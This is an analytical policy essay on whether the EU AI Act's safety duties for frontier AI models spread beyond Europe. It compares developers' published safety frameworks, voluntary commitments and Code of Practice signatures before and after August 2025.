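The left side is the profit outside the EU from the compliant product, which is its revenue there (R₁) minus the compliance costs that grow with sales (V₁). The right side is the profit from a separate non-EU version, which is its revenue (R₂) minus its variable compliance costs (V₂), the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules (F) and the cost of maintaining two versions (D). The one-off cost of EU compliance appears on neither side because the company has already paid it to stay in the EU market.

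D depends mostly on how early the two versions have to diverge. If a rule affects the data a model learns from, the company needs two models, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. If the rule only requires a notice on the screen, the company can add it at the end. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe, to comply with driver-assistance rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

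Enforcement matters before any of these costs do. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without it, companies could ignore a rule even inside the EU and would then have no compliant product to offer elsewhere. So if a developer adopts a practice only because the Commission could otherwise punish it, enforcement is also a cause of any spread of that practice to other countries.

They judged that AI met the conditions fairly well. They put the EU's share of worldwide AI spending at 5% to 20%, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry. Such companies can adopt a standard together, so that none is at a disadvantage to the others. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which companies including Google and Facebook applied worldwide. This precedent looks encouraging for the Code of Practice, though a small group of companies could also coordinate on doing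 the minimum.

Their predictions differed from rule to rule:

| Rule or use in the 2021 draft | Predicted de facto effect | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products such as medical devices | Likely, if the requirements are new | Untested, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules |
| AI that hires or manages workers | Plausible | Untested for the same reason |
| Government and regional uses, such as policing and credit scoring | Unlikely | Untested for the same reason |
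| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weak | Too early, because new transparency requirements took effect only in August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, depending on whether the Act covers them and compliance requires changes to training | The Act covers them, but mostly leaves training methods to the developer |

General-purpose models matter most for this question. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, the Commission's draft had no rules for them, and EU negotiators were still debating whether to add some. The final Act gives providers of these models separate duties instead of extending the high-risk requirements to them, and a developer can often meet those duties without training a different model. Siegmann and Anderljung's main reason to expect a global effect, early forking, is therefore weaker than it might have been. However, a practice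 can also be hard to divide by region because it concerns the whole company or a single model used in every region.

### Which safety practices a developer can split

The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for some of the Act's duties and weak for others, even within one company.

| Safety practice | Can it differ by region? | Where an EU duty is likely to apply in practice |
|---|---|---|
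| Choice of training data and methods | Only with a second model or variant | Worldwide |
| Security of model weights | Hardly, because one stolen copy is enough | Worldwide |
| Internal governance | Hardly | Worldwide |
| Pre-release evaluation | No, if all regions share the model | Worldwide |
| Output filters | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | EU, unless one filter is simpler |
| User notices | Yes | Either |
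| Release dates | Yes | EU |
| Access tiers | Yes | EU |

If a developer removes detailed texts about dangerous viruses from its training data because of the Act, every user gets a model with less information about viruses, unless the developer pays for a second training run. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is much cheaper, so a developer could fine-tune one base model into a more cautious European variant. But it would then have to test both variants.

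Security is even harder to divide by jurisdiction. If a developer stores copies of a model in ten countries and protects only the European ones, a thief can steal one of the others. That copy would be just as dangerous to Europeans, so the developer could hardly claim to protect the model adequately.

A developer can extend its governance beyond the EU cheaply because most of the cost is fixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate for the Commission that a new quality management system for high-risk AI costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A frontier developer would pay more, but it would still gain little from having one risk officer for Europe and another for the rest of the world.

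A company cannot confine what it learns from pre-release evaluation to one region. If tests for the AI Office show that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the developer also knows this about the model Americans use. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that companies may feel compelled to fix such problems globally, particularly if an American court could later conclude that they knew about them. They also speculate that some companies might separate their European products and risk teams so that findings in Europe do not apply elsewhere, though this would be difficult for a developer that offers the same model everywhere.

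A developer that knows about a risk doesn't have to respond the same way everywhere, though. It could run one set of tests, add a strict filter for European users and leave the American service unchanged. A filter usually sits between the model and the user, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect that checking a user's IP address or app store will usually be enough to decide which version to provide. Some users will get around this with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. A developer that lets people download its model loses control over regional filters, so safeguards for open models can last only if they are built into the model.

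Researchers also get better evidence when a developer's practice differs by region. They can put the same question to the European and American versions of a model on the same day, and any difference in the answers probably reflects regional rules, though not necessarily the AI Act. When a practice applies everywhere, researchers have no unaffected region to compare with, so it is hardest to show that the EU caused the practices that spread furthest.

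### Four ways to respond

A developer facing a new EU duty can comply everywhere, make a separate version for the EU, delay or withhold the model there, or carry on as before and risk enforcement. The choice depends on both divisibility and enforcement, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a developer makes $4 billion in annual profit in the EU and $16 billion elsewhere. A safeguard makes its model slightly less useful, which reduces profit by 1% wherever the safeguard is used. Maintaining a separate EU version costs $30 million if the safeguard is a filter and $300 million if it is a change to training. Withholding the new model from the EU for a year would cost a tenth of EU profit, or $400 million. The possible fine is $600 million, as in the earlier examples.

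| Option | Cost if the safeguard is a filter | Cost if it is a change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $200 million | $200 million |
| Make an EU version | $70 million | $340 million |
| Withhold in the EU for a year | $400 million | $400 million |
| Carry on, with a 10% chance of a fine | $60 million | $60 million |
| Carry on, with a 40% chance of a fine | $240 million | $240 million |

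Adding a separate filter for Europeans becomes worthwhile for the developer once the chance of a fine passes about 12%, and changing the training for everyone becomes worthwhile once it passes 33%. The developer therefore does neither at 10% and both at 40%. A risk of losing the EU market would lower both thresholds.

Developers are less likely to adopt a practice that they can't limit to the EU, because they have to weigh its worldwide cost against a European penalty. If enforcement is strong enough to make them adopt it, it applies worldwide. Moderate enforcement would produce mostly regional changes, which do little for people outside the EU and may be easy for a determined attacker to avoid.

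Complying everywhere is cheaper when customers outside the EU value the safeguard or at least don't mind it. Siegmann and Anderljung expect buyers in some markets to see EU compliance as a sign of quality. A bank in Singapore may well prefer a model that has been tested more, but it is unlikely to pay extra for one that refuses more of its questions.

Withholding a product from Europe costs less for a company that can leave out one feature and keep selling many other things there than for a developer whose main product is the model. Such a developer may still want a short delay, so it can see how the Commission treats a rival's model before submitting its own. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some companies would launch elsewhere first and take on the cost of EU compliance later.

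Carrying on in breach of the rules makes sense when the breach is hard to detect or the Commission seems unlikely to act. It became riskier when the grace period ended in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026), President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google almost $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large platforms. A developer might hope that such threats will make the Commission cautious, which would reduce the risk again. But the same article reports that OpenAI and Google promised to keep cooperating with the Commission and to comply with the new rules. These promises are weak evidence either way, because no large developer is likely to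 announce that it has chosen to break the law.

### Models and features that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies have withheld AI products from the EU, but their reasons often have little to do with the AI Act's safety duties.

Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the policy environment as shaped by the AI Act, but does not report Meta naming any particular law. Data protection rules are another plausible source of the uncertainty, because developers train models on text and images that contain personal information. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes slower releases of language models to those rules.

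If uncertainty was Meta's real reason, enforcement could make withholding less common. Siegmann and Anderljung note that competent enforcement can lower the cost of compliance because it shows companies what the rules mean. A few clear decisions by the Commission might reassure a cautious developer more than another year of guidance would.

Apple's case is better documented. In September 2026 it launched Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Apple claims that regulators interpret that law as requiring it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* treats the exact reasons as unknown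 and mentions the AI Act's new rules while discussing the dispute, so a reader could easily conclude that the AI Act was responsible.

Apple's explanation fits the launch, because Mac users in the EU do get Siri AI, and a problem with the AI model would presumably have kept it off Macs too. But Apple also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals off the iPhone, and iDNES.cz quotes a comment to Reuters that the decision was Apple's alone. A company that withholds a product can use its absence to turn customers against a law, so its stated reason needs checking even when it is specific.

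The Siri case also supports one of Siegmann and Anderljung's less prominent predictions. They expected much of the Digital Markets Act to have no strong global effect, because companies could treat Europe differently at little cost and would gain a lot by keeping the forbidden practices elsewhere. Apple has left a feature out in Europe and kept selling iPhones there, rather than opening the iPhone to rival assistants worldwide.

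A third case concerns access for public authorities. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) appeared in September, but The Portugal Post had reported in June that the EU's cybersecurity agency already had access to Claude Mythos. The two reports either concern different models or disagree about when access began. An agency's access depends on an agreement with the company, so a delay doesn't show that the Act kept a product from European customers.

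These cases show that withholding a model is a realistic option, though none clearly shows a developer doing so because of the duties in Article 55. A researcher who counts delayed launches therefore has to find out which law caused each delay before attributing it to AI Act enforcement.

### What the sceptics dispute

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler doubts that the EU will set a global standard for AI and argues that the Act's effect abroad depends on how a company builds and sells its system. He expects the rules for AI in machinery or medical devices to spread because manufacturers save money by making one product for all markets, although foreign companies and governments will help write the technical standards. Software is easier to vary between markets. A supplier of hiring software may build a separate model for each client or country, and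 would then follow the EU's rules only for the European ones. He suspects that such companies would test less carefully where no regulator could check.

Engler contrasts this with LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one international network of users. The company cannot easily separate the European part of that network, so a change to the algorithms affects all users.

His argument concerns high-risk uses and notices to users, and he wrote it before the Act included duties for frontier models, but it still helps in analyzing those duties. The underlying model resembles LinkedIn because customers in every country share it. The filters, settings and applications around it are more like the hiring software. His doubts therefore apply to what a developer adds to a model for each market, but much less to how the developer secures or evaluates the model.

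Engler disagrees with Siegmann and Anderljung about whether notices telling users they are talking to a chatbot will spread beyond Europe. Engler expects most websites to show them everywhere, because adding one is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung reply that showing the notice only to Europeans is also trivial, so it will spread only if customers elsewhere come to expect it. When both options take almost no effort, the theory doesn't predict which one companies will choose, and they will probably decide based on habit or reputation. The answer matters little for frontier safety, because a notice does not make a model less capable of helping with a cyberattack.

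*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) accepts that the Act will probably influence the rest of the world, but argues that countries following the EU's example would also adopt the Act's weaknesses. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law. Providers of high-risk systems often check their own compliance against technical requirements. The paper argues that this approach gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Almada and Radu see a particular danger in the EU's attempt to shape a Council of Europe treaty on AI along the same lines, because that treaty could otherwise have filled some of the gaps.

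Most of this criticism is about high-risk systems. Almada and Radu discuss general-purpose models only briefly, noting that the original draft classified risk by intended use, which works poorly for models with many uses, and that the final text added a separate regime for them. But one can make a similar objection to the Code of Practice, which lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. If companies and governments worldwide came to treat the Code as the definition of responsible development, that discretion would spread along with the testing requirements, and a government that wanted a fixed limit might find it harder to argue for one.

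### The model that never leaves the company

The Brussels effect is weakest for a model that a developer uses only internally in the United States, because EU rules normally apply to models on the EU market. Such a model has no European users to protect with a filter and no launch to delay, and the Commission cannot threaten to remove it from the EU market.

Such a model can still harm Europeans, for instance if someone steals it or it attacks computers outside the company. But a territorial rule usually depends on a sale, an office or a customer in the territory, and the model's first link to Europe might be the harm itself.

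The Act may still reach some models that stay in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The Commission's position is that internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, which leaves room for argument. Suppose model A never leaves the company but filters dangerous requests for model B, which Europeans use. Model A is arguably essential to B's service. If A only helped researchers design B, the link would be weaker, and the developer could point to the exclusion for models used in research and development before they reach the market. If A were used only for experiments that led to no product, the Commission would have very little basis for applying the Act.

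Even where the law applies, the Commission would have to discover that the model exists. The Commission's influence would also be indirect, because it would be using one model's access to the European market to control another model.

The Act may affect internal models more through practices that are hard to limit to certain models than through the Commission's direct powers. If a developer secures its computing cluster because the Act requires it to protect model B, and the weights of internal model A are on the same cluster, A gets the same protection. A risk officer appointed under the Code may ask about both. The developer can limit this effect, for example by moving A to a separate cluster and leaving it out of the officer's responsibilities. Excluding A would save less on security, because separate systems cost money, than on evaluation, where the developer could skip the tests on A.

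## Document comparison: what developers did before the duties applied

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Documents from before that date show roughly what each developer was already doing, which matters because the duties can add only practices that a developer did not already have.

### What the published frameworks promised

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. For each measure, it collects relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards (documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and tests) and similar sources. For most measures, it includes passages from at least five companies.

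So the draft's measures mostly covered practices that part of the industry had already written about. But five is fewer than half of the companies in the study, and a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure. For example, if a measure requires outside testing before a release, a company's statement that it may consult outside experts is relevant but commits it to very little. The study did not assess whether any company would comply.

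The study's result for "most measures" applies to the draft Code and may not hold exactly for the final text, which was published a day before the study and has a different structure. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final safety chapter has ten, according to ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Having fewer commitments doesn't necessarily mean the final Code demands less, because each commitment contains several measures.

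METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a better idea of which practices were already common among developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by March 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that included it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
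| Safeguards on released models | 11 |
| Internal or external accountability | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Even the Code's strictest rule, which forbids releasing a model with unacceptable risks, had a precedent in eight of the twelve frameworks. But the commitments in the frameworks differed a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some mention deleting a model's weights in an extreme case, while others only mention pausing development.

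Many of the promises were also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. A company lost points for writing that it "may consider" an action instead of committing to it. METR's results look much better because it checked only whether each element was present.

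A low score doesn't mean that a company would have broken EU law, since the criteria resemble the Code's measures but are not the same. Two of the frameworks, Google DeepMind's and xAI's, date from after 2 August 2025. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The Code's state-of-the-art requirement could therefore in principle oblige most developers to do much more, using only practices that at least one company had already tried.

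A company may not follow the framework it publishes. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. A researcher who read only the draft would have overestimated what xAI did without enforcement.

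### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies also agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. The White House did not set up any way to monitor compliance, and a company that broke a commitment faced no penalty.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

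Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. Frontier developers therefore started from a higher baseline than the average.

The companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in a table. Either way, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, Google scored 33% and Meta scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was another weak area, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

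All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to describe their models' capabilities. The deterrence model predicts this pattern when promises carry no penalties, since companies will mostly keep the ones that are already in their commercial interest.

The study can't show that penalties would have raised the scores. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish details of how they protect their weights. Some commitments, such as a promise to "protect children", were too vague to enforce because they didn't specify what a company had to do. The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing them.

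The commitments that companies made around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul provide a simpler test, because they included publishing a safety framework. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, eight had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues lists only six, including the French developer Mistral. The difference seems to come from IBM and Samsung, which published similar documents that METR does not include among its twelve.

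Publishing a framework takes little effort, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. If at least six of 20 companies still failed to publish one, an enforceable duty could have a real effect on developers like these. It would add less at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all had frameworks before the summit's promises were due to take effect.

### Demands that went beyond existing practice

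In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two days after the final Code, Henry Papadatos listed what he saw as the Code's advances over existing practice. He had contributed feedback to the Code and works at SaferAI, which produced the scoring study, so he knew the frameworks well but was not neutral about the Code.

Papadatos's list includes formal risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm, and the risk estimate based on it. He argues that companies usually just compared test results with a capability threshold. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly. With a threshold, the company can decide whether that score is high enough to require more safeguards. To estimate the risk, it would also have to consider how many people might try to misuse the model, how much the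 model would help them and what else might stop them.

Developers had done part of this work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks describe threat modelling but do not include the companies' complete risk models. Meta published scenarios, such as a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex biological work. None of the twelve companies in the scoring study published probability or severity scores. The Act could therefore change what companies write down a lot, but the Code accepts estimates as loose as "moderate", so their analysis might change little.

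Independent external evaluation had more precedent. Eight of the 16 companies in the White House study had published evidence that outsiders had tested their models for flaws. But developers mostly decided when to involve outsiders. OpenAI's framework provided for independent evaluators when the company considered them warranted, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Under the Code, outside evaluators take part unless an exception applies. This default could matter most when a developer is in a hurry, because it would then be least likely to invite them voluntarily.

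The Code's requirement to forecast when a developer's models will reach a higher risk tier was newer. A signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to explain its assumptions. None of METR's nine common elements is such a forecast, but METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, includes these estimates for every systemic risk. A forecast takes little work to write, and it makes a developer safer only if the developer uses it, for instance to start building a safeguard a year before it needs one.

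Of the demands, reporting to a regulator had the least precedent, partly because no regulator had the legal power to receive such reports. Anthropic had promised to inform the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. OpenAI had no written requirement to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's own risk threshold. Model cards already contained some of what goes into a Model Report, but a company could decide what to leave out, and could publish the card late or not at all. Before the Code set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, companies decided case by case.

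Developers had done little to assign responsibility for risk internally, although other industries solved this problem long ago and fixing it requires no new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison already had capability thresholds, so Papadatos seems to overstate the change by also counting predefined risk tiers as an advance. The Code adds the requirements that the tiers be measurable and include at least one that the developer's models have not reached.

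### Did any framework cover all four risks?

Papadatos wrote in July 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and manipulation.

Most frameworks clearly left out loss of control, manipulation or both. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but neither of these risks. Google DeepMind's had no category for manipulation until September 2025. Anthropic had considered highly persuasive models, but concluded that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it. Nvidia's framework included manipulation and treated a model's autonomy as a factor that affects risk, but did not list loss of control as a separate risk.

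OpenAI is a difficult case because it replaced its framework with a second version on 15 April 2025. In March 2025, METR listed the first version as covering cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (including a model's ability to copy itself), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These correspond closely to the Code's four risks. The second version moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate category for further research and no longer tracked persuasion. METR's December edition lists only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for OpenAI.

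Papadatos's claim was true when he wrote it, but a few months earlier it would have been true only if OpenAI's treatment of the four risks was not "comprehensive", which is a matter of judgement. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much change a researcher can attribute to the Act. If OpenAI added manipulation back after August 2025, that would be a new practice compared with July but the return of an old one compared with March. OpenAI also dropped the category while the EU was still drafting the Code, so the prospect of a European duty was not enough to make OpenAI keep it then.

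### The baseline, demand by demand

The table combines this evidence. The costs are rough judgements because the Code contains no prices, only a recital that assessing and mitigating systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources". The last column gives an upper limit on how much the Act could change developers' practices, not a prediction.

| Demand | Precedent before August 2025 | Cost to the developer | Room left for an EU effect |
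|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework with risk tiers | Wide among leading developers | Low | Small for them, large for developers with no framework |
| Coverage of all four named risks | OpenAI until April 2025, then none | Medium, because each risk needs its own tests | Medium |
| Formal risk modelling and estimates | Some modelling, but no published probability or severity scores | Medium | Large on paper, uncertain in practice |
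| Independent external evaluation | Common, but mostly at the developer's discretion | Medium, or high if it delays a release | Medium |
| Forecasts of when tiers will be reached | Very little | Low | Large on paper, probably small in practice |
| Model Report to a regulator | Public model cards, and voluntary government access at OpenAI and Anthropic | Medium | Large |
| Serious incident reports to a regulator | Little | Low until an incident happens | Large |
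| Named people responsible for risk and audit | Detailed at Anthropic, weak at most others | Low | Medium to large |
| Security of model weights | Promises in 11 of 12 frameworks, but little public evidence | High | Unknown |
| No release if risks are unacceptable | Conditions in 8 of 12 frameworks | Potentially very high | Small on paper, unknown in practice |

The Act had the most room to change reports, estimates and responsibilities, which are mostly inexpensive. The documents cannot show how much room it had to change the two most expensive practices, security and holding back dangerous models. A developer with excellent security may publish nothing about it, and a promise to hold back a dangerous model requires nothing of the developer until it has one.

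A framework may also leave out less demanding practices that a developer follows. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended testing of its models, but the framework it used in mid-2025 did not commit it to looking for new kinds of risk before a release. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for the earlier testing because they could not tell whether Anthropic still did it. If it did, the Code's requirement for open-ended testing would change less at Anthropic than its framework suggests.

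### Whether the frameworks already anticipated the Act

The baseline may already include some effect of the Act. The Commission published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI then published its second framework in April 2025, Anthropic published a new version of its framework in May, and Meta updated its framework on 14 July, four days after the final Code appeared. All three companies could read what the EU planned to ask for. If they changed their frameworks to match, the true baseline was lower and the Act's effect was larger than the table suggests.

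Most of the basic elements are older than the drafts of the Code, however. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. By August 2024, METR had found capability thresholds, security measures and conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Papadatos describes the Code's framework as similar to the companies' existing ones, so the drafters may well have borrowed from the companies. The drafts cannot explain why these three developers' frameworks contain those elements, although they could explain later changes to the details.

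The Code's effect on the other companies is harder to determine. METR's list grew from three frameworks to twelve between August 2024 and March 2025, while drafts of the Code were coming out and companies were fulfilling their Seoul promises. Either could have led a company to publish, and a framework's date doesn't show which did. A company that had signed in Seoul but had no plans to sell its models in the EU would be a better test, because the Code would have given it little reason to write a framework.

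## Before-and-after observation: what changed from August 2025

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, the AI Act's duties applied to new frontier models, but the Commission could not yet fine their developers. A change in safety practices during that year could therefore have come from the duties themselves or from developers expecting future fines.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Those five companies and Anthropic are still on the list. It does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

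Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic wrote on its site that it was signing because the Code promotes transparency, safety and accountability, and because the frameworks the Code requires build on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that sees the Code as an extension of its existing policy probably doesn't expect signing to change much.

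Anthropic also praised flexible standards, citing as an example a recent update to its policy that clarified which attackers its security measures had to withstand. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the update narrowed this group. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Under the Code, a signatory's Security Goal should cover insiders, so the AI Office could reasonably ask which ones Anthropic still plans for.

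Google signed the Code with reservations. Its executive Kent Walker warned that the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). xAI was harsher in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety, but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI has to show by means other than the Code that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

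Meta refused to sign any chapter of the Code. Chatham House quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as claiming that the Code's over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Unlike xAI, he didn't exempt the safety chapter from this criticism.

Companies may have signed for reasons they did not advertise. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Chatham House also thinks that many companies signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputation. If so, the prospect of enforcement helped produce the signatures a year before enforcement began. But signing is easy, and it matters more whether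 the signatories then did anything differently.

### The public frameworks three months later

In November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were still using public safety frameworks published before the duties began three months earlier. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the frameworks then in force with the Code shows which companies had published new ones.

| Developer | Position on the Code | Framework in force in November 2025 | Visible change since 2 August |
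|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | May 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | Signed | April 2025 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | August 2025 | Removed the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded |
| Meta | Refused | July 2025 | None |

Google DeepMind's update fits the Code best, because it adds a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes this threshold as exploratory. Google DeepMind's framework also has two thresholds for models that speed up AI research, which is not one of the four risks. Google DeepMind may have been extending its framework in several directions, including one that the Code happened to require.

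xAI removed its thresholds within three weeks of agreeing to sign the safety chapter, although the Code calls for measurable risk tiers. Its signature evidently did not prevent this.

OpenAI's framework had some obvious gaps. It sets two levels for each risk, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs stronger security and safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and a model at the Critical level can lead OpenAI to halt development. But the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between most of these levels and particular tests or numbers. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not added such a link to its public framework, nor had it restored persuasion as a risk category after dropping it in April.

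A company may have changed internally even if its public framework is old. OpenAI, for example, could have sent the AI Office a longer, unpublished document that covers all four risks. Mistral had published no framework before August 2025, so it probably had the most to write if any of its models pose systemic risk. But it could write a complete framework without publishing it.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments across the industry in January 2026 still relied on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gave outsiders more access, it usually did so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely saw, and it could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest of its four proposed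 levels of assurance. So after five months, the Code's default of independent evaluation had not visibly changed industry practice.

### Anthropic's policy before and after

Anthropic has documented its later changes in more detail. It kept version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy until 24 February 2026 and launched Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under that version. It then published five versions in less than five months, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. The table draws on version 3.4's changelog and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

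| Topic | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Outside experts comment on assessments | Outsiders run tests "as appropriate", and must review a risk report only in narrow circumstances |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research, with cyber operations under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research |
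| Named responsibility | A Responsible Scaling Officer | The same officer |
| Security | Current protections, with a stricter standard for more capable models | Current protections, with the stricter standard as a recommendation to the whole industry |

The voluntary policy's coverage of the four risks moved away from the Code in some respects. It no longer covers radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, all of which the Code requires signatories to consider. But it now covers sabotage by an AI system, which falls under loss of control.

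The external review in version 3.4 is fairly demanding. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a report with almost nothing blacked out, and publishes its disagreements. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a model could automate its AI research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has had the power to ask for a review since April 2026. The reviewers examine Anthropic's reasoning about the model, while the Code calls for outsiders to test the model itself.

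Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not this voluntary policy, to comply with the law. It published the framework in December 2025 for California's new AI safety law and, in its words, "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Two months later Anthropic removed several of these risks from the voluntary policy, but it could not drop them from the compliance framework as easily. This is some evidence that legal duties can make a developer keep covering a risk.

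It is weaker evidence that EU duties did so. Anthropic published the compliance framework on 19 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That was less than two weeks before the Californian law took effect but more than four months after the EU duties did. Anthropic's summary of the framework also leaves out harmful manipulation, which a document written mainly for the EU would presumably have included.

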